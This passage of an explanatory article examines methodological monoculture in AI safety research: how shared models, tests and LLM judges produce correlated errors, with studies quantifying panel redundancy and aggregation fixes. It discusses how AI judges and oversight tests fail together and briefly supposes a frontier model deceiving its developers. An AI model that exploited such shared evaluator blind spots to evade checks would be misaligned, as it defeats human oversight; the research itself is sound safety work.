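# Methodological monoculture in AI safety research and the case for diversifying it

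## What is a methodological monoculture, and why does it matter?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. The field has a methodological monoculture when many research groups depend on the same models, tools, data, testers or assumptions. This becomes a problem when the shared element is wrong. If ten groups report the same finding using the same instrument, a fault in that instrument undermines all ten results, so together they are closer to one confirmation than to ten. One possible response is for funders and government institutes to deliberately support dissimilar approaches, although spreading people and money over more approaches means less progress on each.

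The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to a single blight. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, formalized the idea for algorithms, using hiring as their main case. If every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, a good applicant whom it underrates is underrated everywhere, and the firms together can end up with worse hires than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgement. They add that this harm occurs only under certain conditions. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, applied the term to science, describing monocultures in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the alternatives and leave science more vulnerable to error.

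### Who does the research, and with what

Much of the work happens inside labs, the companies that build the largest AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety teams are a small part of these companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of published work in the field, puts safety staff at under 5% of the workforce at one large lab and under 1% at another. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems or fund research on their safety. Singapore's institute hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose first chapter, on risk assessment, covers evaluations of AI systems, loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for testing. An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI model that judges whether an AI system is dangerous or well behaved. Labs also bring in outside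 evaluators, which are companies or nonprofits that test a model independently of its maker. Academics and independent researchers also do this work, and funders pay many of them. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the Arb Research review.

These groups use a fairly short list of models, tests and methods. A base model is the pretrained model that researchers use as the starting point for a study or for further training. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few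 active features that people can try to interpret.

A research agenda is a line of work defined by its main method and its assumptions about the problem. Every technique and test may fail under certain conditions, called its failure modes. A field gains depth by concentrating people, money and tools on one approach.

### Agreement, money and people

Suppose five groups test a new model and all conclude that it does not deceive its users. They may agree because the model is honest and each group found good evidence of that. Diversification should not try to remove this kind of agreement. Correlated errors are mistakes that different groups or methods tend to make on the same cases, so there are none when every group is right. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses a milder case, in which experts' opinions depend on each other because they share information. If five groups all read the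 same accurate document, they are right, but the fifth adds little to what the first already reported.

The five groups may also agree because they all ran the same deception test, which cannot detect one kind of deception. To an outsider, this looks the same as agreement based on good evidence, and the groups themselves may not notice the problem. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) summarises Messeri and Crockett's argument that a tool's technical success can hide its methodological commitments, and that AI tools can narrow the options researchers consider without seeming to restrict them.

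Sharing a tool does not necessarily mean sharing an error, though. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares three kinds of hiring market: one where all firms share an ordinary algorithm, one where each firm has its own, and one where all share an algorithm that pools many independent estimates. The shared pooled algorithm did best, followed closely by the separate algorithms, and the ordinary shared one did worst. The results depended on how many independent estimates went into the decisions. So a deception test that five groups share could be the best one available because it combines five approaches.

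Concentrated funding is also different from methodological monoculture. One funder might pay all five groups and require them to use five different methods, or five funders might each pay for the same method. Funding can cause methods to converge, and relying on one funder has its own drawbacks, but the source of funding does not by itself make a measurement wrong.

Similarity of people is harder to separate from similarity of methods. In an interview with Scientific American, Messeri and Crockett distinguish a "monoculture of knowing", in which researchers drift towards the questions AI tools are good at answering, from a "monoculture of the knower", in which AI tools with one standpoint replace a range of human perspectives. The distinction holds for human researchers too, since people with very different backgrounds can all run the same flawed benchmark. But similar backgrounds can also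 lead to similar errors. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures?*, a study of safety-critical software, point out that developers who went to similar schools and used similar reference books may share "mental blind spots" even if they never communicate. People also dispute how alike AI safety researchers are. In a forum thread on *intellectual diversity in ai safety*, one researcher doubted that the field was as much of a monoculture as the post claimed, having entered it before reading its best-known book and while disliking the approach of its best-known early institute.

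The case for diversifying rests on the risk that researchers who use the same methods will make the same errors. Funding and staffing matter here only to the extent that they lead to shared errors. Changing the funders and staff would not help if everyone kept using the same faulty test.

### How much is agreement worth?

To measure shared error, researchers need a set of cases with known answers. They give each signal (a test, a judge, a study) a column, marking 1 for each case it got wrong and 0 for each it got right, and then correlate every pair of columns. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains the correlation for pairs of programs. At 1, they fail on exactly the same inputs; near 0, their failures barely overlap; and a negative value means their failure patterns are opposite. The average correlation over all pairs is ρ.

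The effective number of independent signals is how many fully independent results would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. For n equally accurate signals with average error correlation ρ it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula goes back to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, where ten people interviewed on one street give a pollster less information than ten people drawn from the whole country. Suppose each of n signals equals the truth plus an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error variance of the signals' average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n², which comes to (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An average of m independent signals would have error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives n_eff.

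In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI models picked the better of two answers on 1,000 items, and their errors correlated at 0.44 on average. The nine verdicts were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 1.99 independent ones.

Adding judges would hardly have helped. As n grows, n_eff approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives for panels of experts. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains why: as the panel grows, error from individual mistakes shrinks, but error from correlation stays constant. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits "tend to be remarkably low". The table applies the formula to a few values.

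| Average error correlation ρ | What 9 signals are worth | What 90 signals are worth | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.22 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With nine signals and a correlation of ρ = 0.44, increasing the number of signals tenfold adds the equivalent of about a quarter of an independent signal, while halving the correlation instead adds more than one. This difference is most of the quantitative argument for diversification.

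A simple model shows how sharing could produce correlations of this size. In *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each voter follows one common source with probability π and otherwise votes independently. Two votes have covariance π²p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the chance that the source is right. If the voters are about as accurate as the source, the correlation between their votes, ρ, is about π². So if nine groups each follow a shared tool for half their verdicts, ρ is about 0.25 and the nine are worth about three independent groups. A correlation of 0.44 would require following the tool about two-thirds of the time.

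The formula makes three assumptions. It treats the signals as equally accurate, but averaging one excellent test with eight poor ones may do worse than using the excellent test alone. It also uses a single correlation for every pair, although a moderate average can hide a few clusters of highly correlated signals. Kohli checked this with a second method that does not need the assumption and got nearly the same answer. Finally, the derivation assumes that errors average zero, as does the standard model that *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) sets out. This last assumption is the most worrying in safety work, because if every test understates a danger by the same amount, the remaining scatter can be uncorrelated and n_eff can be high, yet the average will be wrong however many tests go into it.

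This calculation is also hard to apply to AI safety because it requires known correct answers. Researchers have them for benchmark questions, but nobody knows whether a given frontier model would deceive its developers in a situation no test has covered. Any ρ quoted for the questions that matter most is therefore extrapolated from easier ones, and the true value could be higher or lower. The correlation may also differ between cases where the danger is present and cases where it is absent, a possibility that *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines.

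### When two tests miss the same danger

An average is often the wrong thing to care about. A lab that runs two tests for a dangerous capability wants to know how often both will miss it. Suppose each test misses 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they are not, the chance of a double miss is the chance that one test misses multiplied by the chance that the other misses *given that the first has*, as Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, write it for machine parts. For two tests with the same miss rate p and error correlation ρ, this works out as

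P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second test still helps, since it cuts the misses from 10% to 5.5%. But multiplying the two miss rates gives 1%, which underestimates the risk by a factor of more than five. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn against the same multiplication in engineering: two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands can't be assumed to form a system that fails once in a million.

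Failures can be correlated even between teams that have no contact. In the model that Salako and Strigini start from, each case has a difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly chosen team gets it wrong. Two isolated teams working in the same way then fail together with probability p² plus the variance of difficulty across cases. This is the formula above, with the variance written as ρp(1 − p). For example, the 5.5% figure above results if 2 in every 11 dangers are hard, each team's test independently misses a hard one 55% of the time, and both tests always catch the rest. Each test then misses 10% of all dangers, and both miss 5.5%.

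Keeping groups apart is therefore not enough to make their errors independent. Forced diversity also requires the groups to use different methods. Cases that are hard for one group may then be easy for another, and the formula uses the covariance between the two groups' difficulties instead of the variance. A covariance can be zero or negative, so two suitably different tests could in principle both miss the same case less often than independent tests would.

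With larger panels, correlated errors make a unanimous wrong answer much more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all give the person asking the same wrong answer about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variables that generate the errors, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

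### The argument for diversifying

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, come close to the case for deliberate diversification. They want future research effort to go preferentially to safety techniques whose failure modes are highly uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. They also attach a condition, that researchers should first build up better evidence about which failure modes techniques share, and they call their own analysis "exemplary and not exhaustive". Spelled out and extended to funders and institutes, the argument has five premises:

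1. AI safety research groups share models, tools, data, testers or assumptions to a large degree.
2. This sharing correlates their errors.
3. The correlated errors matter: they affect decisions such as whether to release a model, and other checks do not catch them.
4. A deliberate push by funders or institutes can lower the correlation, and it would not fall as far without one.
5. What the field gains from less correlated errors is greater than what it loses in depth.

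If all five premises hold, funders and institutes should deliberately back dissimilar research agendas and evaluators. The premises are fairly independent, and someone could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion.

The first premise can be checked by counting who uses what. The second needs its own evidence, because of the pooled-algorithm case above, but it has a plausible mechanism. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that separate systems built from the same pretrained parts fail the same individuals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that even different base models tend to have similar architectures, overlapping training data and similar training methods, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlated at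 0.74 to 0.82. This evidence is about models, however, and doesn't establish that research done with them is also correlated. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) observes that nobody had directly tested whether AI agents carrying out whole studies make similar analytical choices when they share a model, and its subtitle calls the agents it examined "methodologically diverse".

On the third premise, some of the harm can be fixed easily, without changing anyone's methods. If a lab believes its two tests jointly miss 1% of dangers, when the true figure is 5.5%, it could correct its estimate and act more cautiously once somebody has measured ρ. The case for diversification therefore depends on the further benefit of catching dangers that the existing tests miss, however carefully people interpret the results.

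The fourth premise makes two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. Research groups might diversify without a push, since a scientist who finds what everyone else overlooked gets the credit for it. Or they might converge, and a push might fail to help because the new methods, despite their different names, miss the same things as the old ones. The difficulty model gives some reason to expect that failure when funders only set up more groups and let them choose their own methods.

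The fifth premise is the one a supporter of concentration should challenge hardest, because the joint-miss formula can favor either side. Suppose a field has spent years refining two closely related tests, so that each misses only 5% of dangers, with an error correlation of 0.5. Both tests miss the same danger 2.6% of the time. Two fully independent tests that are cruder because each had half the people and money, and that each miss 20% of dangers, both miss 4% of the time, so the monoculture does better. If the independent tests miss only 15% each, their joint miss rate falls to 2.25% and they do better. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 16% each, so in this example independence is worth having as long as the loss of depth does not much more than triple each test's miss rate.

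## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Safety tests often produce more model output than people have time to read, so researchers increasingly ask another AI model to judge it. These judges are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and they decide whether an answer is correct or harmful, or which of two answers is better. A single judge may have quirks, so some researchers take a majority vote over models from several companies. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority of a large enough panel is almost certain to be right. But models from different companies may not err independently, and since 2025 several groups have measured how much their errors overlap.

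### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used two public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if models picked at random among the three wrong options. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

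Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who don't know the answer would agree on wrong answers more often than if they picked at random. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these shared features. On HELM, their regression implies agreement of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. A lab that builds its panel of judges from each company's best model is therefore choosing models whose errors are unusually alike.

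Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They start from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. Their measure then asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the models use:

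κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would. CAPA, the study's version of the measure, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. When the study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band, similarity rose with accuracy.

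Shared mistakes matter when one model judges another, because a judge tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The scores a judge gave correlated with how similar each model was to the judge, at 0.84 on average across judges. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish causation, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

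Kim and colleagues ran a related test and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer passes whenever the judge would have given it too. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. This underrating is a problem for safety testing, where the model under test may be more capable than any available judge.

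Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when its errors differed from the weaker model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models.

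### What a panel of judges is worth

Kohli measured how good a panel's verdicts are, which agreement between pairs does not directly show. The panel had nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Besides the comparison of paired answers that gave the figure of two effective votes, Kohli ran the panel on three datasets about reasoning from one sentence to another. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

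The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best single member and with a simulated panel. In the simulation, each judge keeps its own error rates, including higher rates on items that people disagree about, but the judges err independently.

| Dataset | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
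| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench (paired answers) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a margin that could be noise. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, since nobody can tell which judge is best without the correct answers. Comparing the real panels with the simulated ones avoids that problem, and the gap between them was 22 percentage points on MNLI.

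Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. On this task, a tester who accepts a verdict because every judge agrees would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of several hundred.

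Using judges from different developers hardly made their errors more independent. Pairs from the same company had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the panel's value fell to 1.93 independent votes, which implies that the average correlation rose to about 0.44. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the most accurate models share the most errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also made their errors more alike.

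Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give a newer, milder estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. They also tested how well such judges can decide which of two AI systems is better. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference between the systems was statistically significant only if the judges' errors were treated as independent.

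Judges don't always agree, however. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six widely used models on about 350 safety prompts in six languages. The models often gave conflicting verdicts on the same input, and how much they disagreed varied by safety criterion. This task is closer to real safety work than comparing sentences is, and the result suggests that the judges are not copies of one another. But the study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with. Judges can disagree on many borderline cases and still all miss the same clear one, so frequent disagreement doesn't show how often they fail together.

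Models' errors are most correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. All three models also leaned towards predicting that events would happen.

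These figures have two weaknesses. First, some questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The study flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so obvious leaks don't explain the result. However, this filter would miss a leak that reached only one or two of the models. Second, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss by the same amount in the same direction each time. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from events being hard to predict, and would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

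### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

The same worry applies to most of these measurements, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) turn it into a general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study, and Raghavan co-wrote the paper that formalized algorithmic monoculture. The three researchers argue that anyone who says models agree *too much* must first say how much they should agree, a baseline called a null model. Goel and colleagues calculate this baseline from the two models' accuracies, but their null model treats every question as equally hard.

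Differences in question difficulty can make unrelated models look similar. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and any model has a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 45% chance for each hard one. Two models with nothing in common take the test independently. Each is right 70% of the time overall, so under the null model they should be both right or both wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. But they will match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. Their κ is then (0.705 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.30, which a researcher would report as substantial similarity even though the models share only the test.

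Jo and colleagues' first experiment corrects for this. They reanalysed HELM and Hugging Face data using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty term d and a sensitivity a, which captures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

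P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. (In this notation a higher d makes the question easier.) They estimated all these values from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted probability of success from each result, and correlated what was left. When they forced every question to have the same d, they found strong correlations, like the earlier studies. When they let d vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

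Jo and colleagues' result appears to overturn much of the evidence. Goel and colleagues had judged that difficulty was not a significant confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Both findings can be true, because Goel and colleagues were checking why similarity rises with capability, while Jo and colleagues' result is about how much excess similarity there is.

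A flexible enough null model can explain away any correlation, so Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent. They prove that for any pattern of joint successes and failures among m models, there is a hidden variable with at most 2ᵐ values such that the models answer independently once its value is fixed. The variable can simply record which models get a question right, so that fixing it leaves no variation to correlate. For example, if two copies of one model both fail on the same 10% of questions, an analyst can call those questions "hard" and the others "easy", and the copies will look independent within each group. A second theorem covers the less extreme case, showing that the leftover correlations go to zero as the null model grows richer and fits the data more closely. The leftover correlations on both leaderboards did shrink towards zero when Jo and colleagues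 added more dimensions of ability to the null model.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows this happening with ordinary models. They kept the item response model fixed and changed which AI models they analysed. When they included only OpenAI's models from HELM, the estimated excess correlation among those models was little more than noise, even though they probably share architecture and training data. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They found the same pattern with 57 small models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The 40 random forests in this group looked independent when analysed alone and correlated when other types were added.

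This happens because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model in a sample fails the same questions, the method rates those questions as very hard and treats the shared failure as expected. Results from other models that answer them correctly would show that the questions were hard only for that group. The method therefore misses monoculture when all the models are alike, and Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether HELM's models are independent or too similar for the method to detect it. The Hugging Face data were clearer. When Jo and colleagues allowed two dimensions of ability, the models formed two clusters that matched who had built them better than overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. They conclude that some monoculture exists on that leaderboard.

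Much of this dispute is about why the safety judges on a panel fail together, and it doesn't change how often they do. In the made-up example, both models are wrong on about 15% of questions, and a tester who relies on both will miss those cases whatever the reason. The same is true of Salako and Strigini's isolated software teams. So Kohli's measurements of how often the panel was wrong stand regardless of the null model.

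The remedy for shared mistakes depends on their cause. A different kind of evaluator might catch a case that is hard only for the current generation of language models, but not one that is hard for every possible evaluator. Suppose a trained chemist would spot a dangerous answer at once, but every AI judge passes it. Jo and colleagues' method, fitted to the AI judges alone, would classify that answer as a hard item and find no excess correlation, even though a safety institute would want the chemist for exactly this kind of case.

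Kohli's data can partly separate the two, because they include a measure of how difficult each item is for people. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, which removes any dependence beyond that shared difficulty, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The human labels gave a similar result. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100 and found that they carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset. Random draws share only the item, so this loss comes entirely from some items being harder for people than others. It corresponds to error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 among the AI judges.

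Many of the judges' shared errors are therefore on items that people don't find hard, at least on these tasks. That supports looking for different kinds of evaluators more than adding another company's model. The evidence is only moderately strong, because disagreement among annotators is a rough measure of difficulty, and a judge's "error" on a contested item may be a reasonable minority opinion. But when Kohli checked the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Judging whether one sentence implies another is also very different from judging whether an AI agent is concealing something.

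### Can better vote-counting recover the lost information?

Kohli tested whether combining the votes differently could make up for the judges' lack of independence. An established method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and another method gives more accurate judges more weight. At best, these two closed 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one, and on MNLI Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote. A third method, which chose weights according to how the judges' errors correlated, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Removing judges sometimes worked better than reweighting them. On MNLI, removing any one of six of the nine judges made the panel more accurate.

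Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. That goes beyond the evidence, because Dawid–Skene assumes that the judges err independently once the right answer is fixed, and weighting judges by accuracy makes no correction for redundancy either. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop that assumption. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. For yes-or-no verdicts J₁, J₂ and so on, each written as 1 or 0, the probability of a set of votes given the true answer y is

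P(J | y) ∝ exp( Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ )

Here hⱼ is judge j's own tendency to vote yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on the true answer, y. If the W values are the same for every y, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant judges. If the W values change with y, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other.

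Suppose, in an example based on one of their theorems, that a large panel of judges is sorting answers into harmful and harmless. On harmless answers, the judges vote fairly independently, and most but not all of them vote "harmless". On harmful answers, nearly all of them vote the same way, usually "harmful" but sometimes "harmless". A near-unanimous "harmless" vote is therefore a sign of harm, because harmless answers draw more dissent, but an ordinary count treats it as the strongest possible evidence that the answer is harmless. A rule that assumes independence makes this mistake every time nearly all the judges vote "harmless" on a harmful answer, however large the panel is, while the best rule's error rate falls towards zero as judges are added. The example is stylised, and nobody has shown that real judges behave this way on harmful content.

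On real data the gains were smaller but still substantial. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six judges decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The full Ising rule was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time on these tasks, against 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted majority vote. The simpler Ising rule, which is only a weighted vote with corrected weights, also beat the ordinary weighted vote on all three tasks, by 3 to 6 points.

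The two sets of results are hard to compare exactly because the tasks differ and Balasubramanian and colleagues do not compare their rule with a simulated independent panel. We therefore can't tell what share of the gap their rule closes. Their method works without correct answers but needs a lot of data. Their best results used between 1,000 and 3,000 sets of votes for fitting, and a lab investigating a rare kind of misbehavior may have only a handful of cases. Their proofs cover the best possible rule, but in practice researchers have to use an approximate fitting procedure that may not find it. Hossain and colleagues add that the most suitable voting method depends on whether most judges share the errors or only a smaller group does. They recommend first using trusted examples to choose the method, which again requires correct answers.

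Counting rules are also limited because a rule that uses only the votes must treat identical sets of votes identically. On Kohli's MNLI items, the judges were unanimous and right 290 times, and unanimous and wrong 29 times. Overturning a unanimous verdict improves accuracy only if verdicts of that kind are wrong more often than they are right. Otherwise, the best a rule can do is accept them all, including the mistakes.

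### What training can and cannot fix

Developers would have to prevent those unanimous mistakes earlier, when they train the models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines how far that is possible if all the models learn from a single dataset. It finds that the chance of k models all getting the same case wrong depends on why a single model gets it wrong.

Sometimes models fail together because of missing data. If a rare group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of n people contains nobody from that group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one person in a thousand and a sample of 1,000 people, that happens 37% of the time. All k models may then fail on the group however often they are retrained, because nothing in the data distinguishes it. To bring the chance of missing the group below 1%, the sample has to be about 4.6 times as large. The paper proves that in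 the worst case the amount of data has to grow with log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable joint failure rate. That growth is slow, but adding models can't replace the additional data.

In other cases the data are adequate and the model was unlucky in the random choices made during training, such as its starting values. Retraining with fresh random choices then helps. The paper's guarantee applies to learning methods that are stable in a particular sense: with the random choices held fixed, two different samples lead to the same prediction on a given case with probability at least 1 − ρ. If a single model gets that case wrong with probability q, below one half, then for most samples the chance that all k models get it wrong is at most

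(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, three models all fail together at most 2.7% of the time and five at most 0.24%, and this holds for at least 90% of samples. This stability requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with the square of 1/ρ or faster. Giving each model its own share of the data is therefore usually more practical, according to the paper. Each model then learns from less data, but the models no longer share gaps.

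These theorems concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, and the paper does not settle what happens when models share pretrained components, as many current systems do. Still, they suggest why Kohli found so little benefit in mixing developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* points out that all the major models learn from large parts of the public internet. If a kind of dangerous behavior is missing from that material, judges from seven companies may all fail to recognize it, and an eighth would help only if its training data included that behavior.

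## What do researchers miss when they study the same few base models and datasets?

Most safety experiments use the same few AI models, and the results may depend on which ones. If many groups choose the same model, they can mistake one of its quirks for a general fact about AI, and repeating the experiment on that model will seem to confirm it. A shared dataset carries the same risk.

### Which models recur, and why

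Researchers outside the labs rely heavily on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run, inspect and retrain the models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma appear often, but few counts of their use exist. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviewed 274 papers on the security of AI agents and found Llama models in half of them (137). Of those, 102 tested Llama directly and 31 only discussed it. There seems to be no similar count for alignment or interpretability research, so nobody can say precisely how concentrated that work is.

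Researchers converge on the same few models mostly for practical reasons. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) is a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. It tests nine closed models through their outputs alone. For tests that need a model's weights and internal activity, it uses five open models, four of which come from just two families. Two are Qwen models, and the other two are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, which other researchers made by training a Llama model further. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model.

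Researchers choosing among open models tend to favor small, familiar ones. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a study of how to strengthen models against jailbreaks, justifies using Llama and Qwen by their popularity, their low training cost, and the ease of comparing and reproducing results. Researchers also favor models that already have published sparse autoencoders or work with existing testing software. Past use of a model then leads to more use. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on four Qwen models because earlier research on mathematical reasoning had mostly used Qwen, even though the paper questions that research.

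### Random rewards that improved a model's mathematics

The clearest example comes from research on capabilities, not safety. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with rewards that should not work. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

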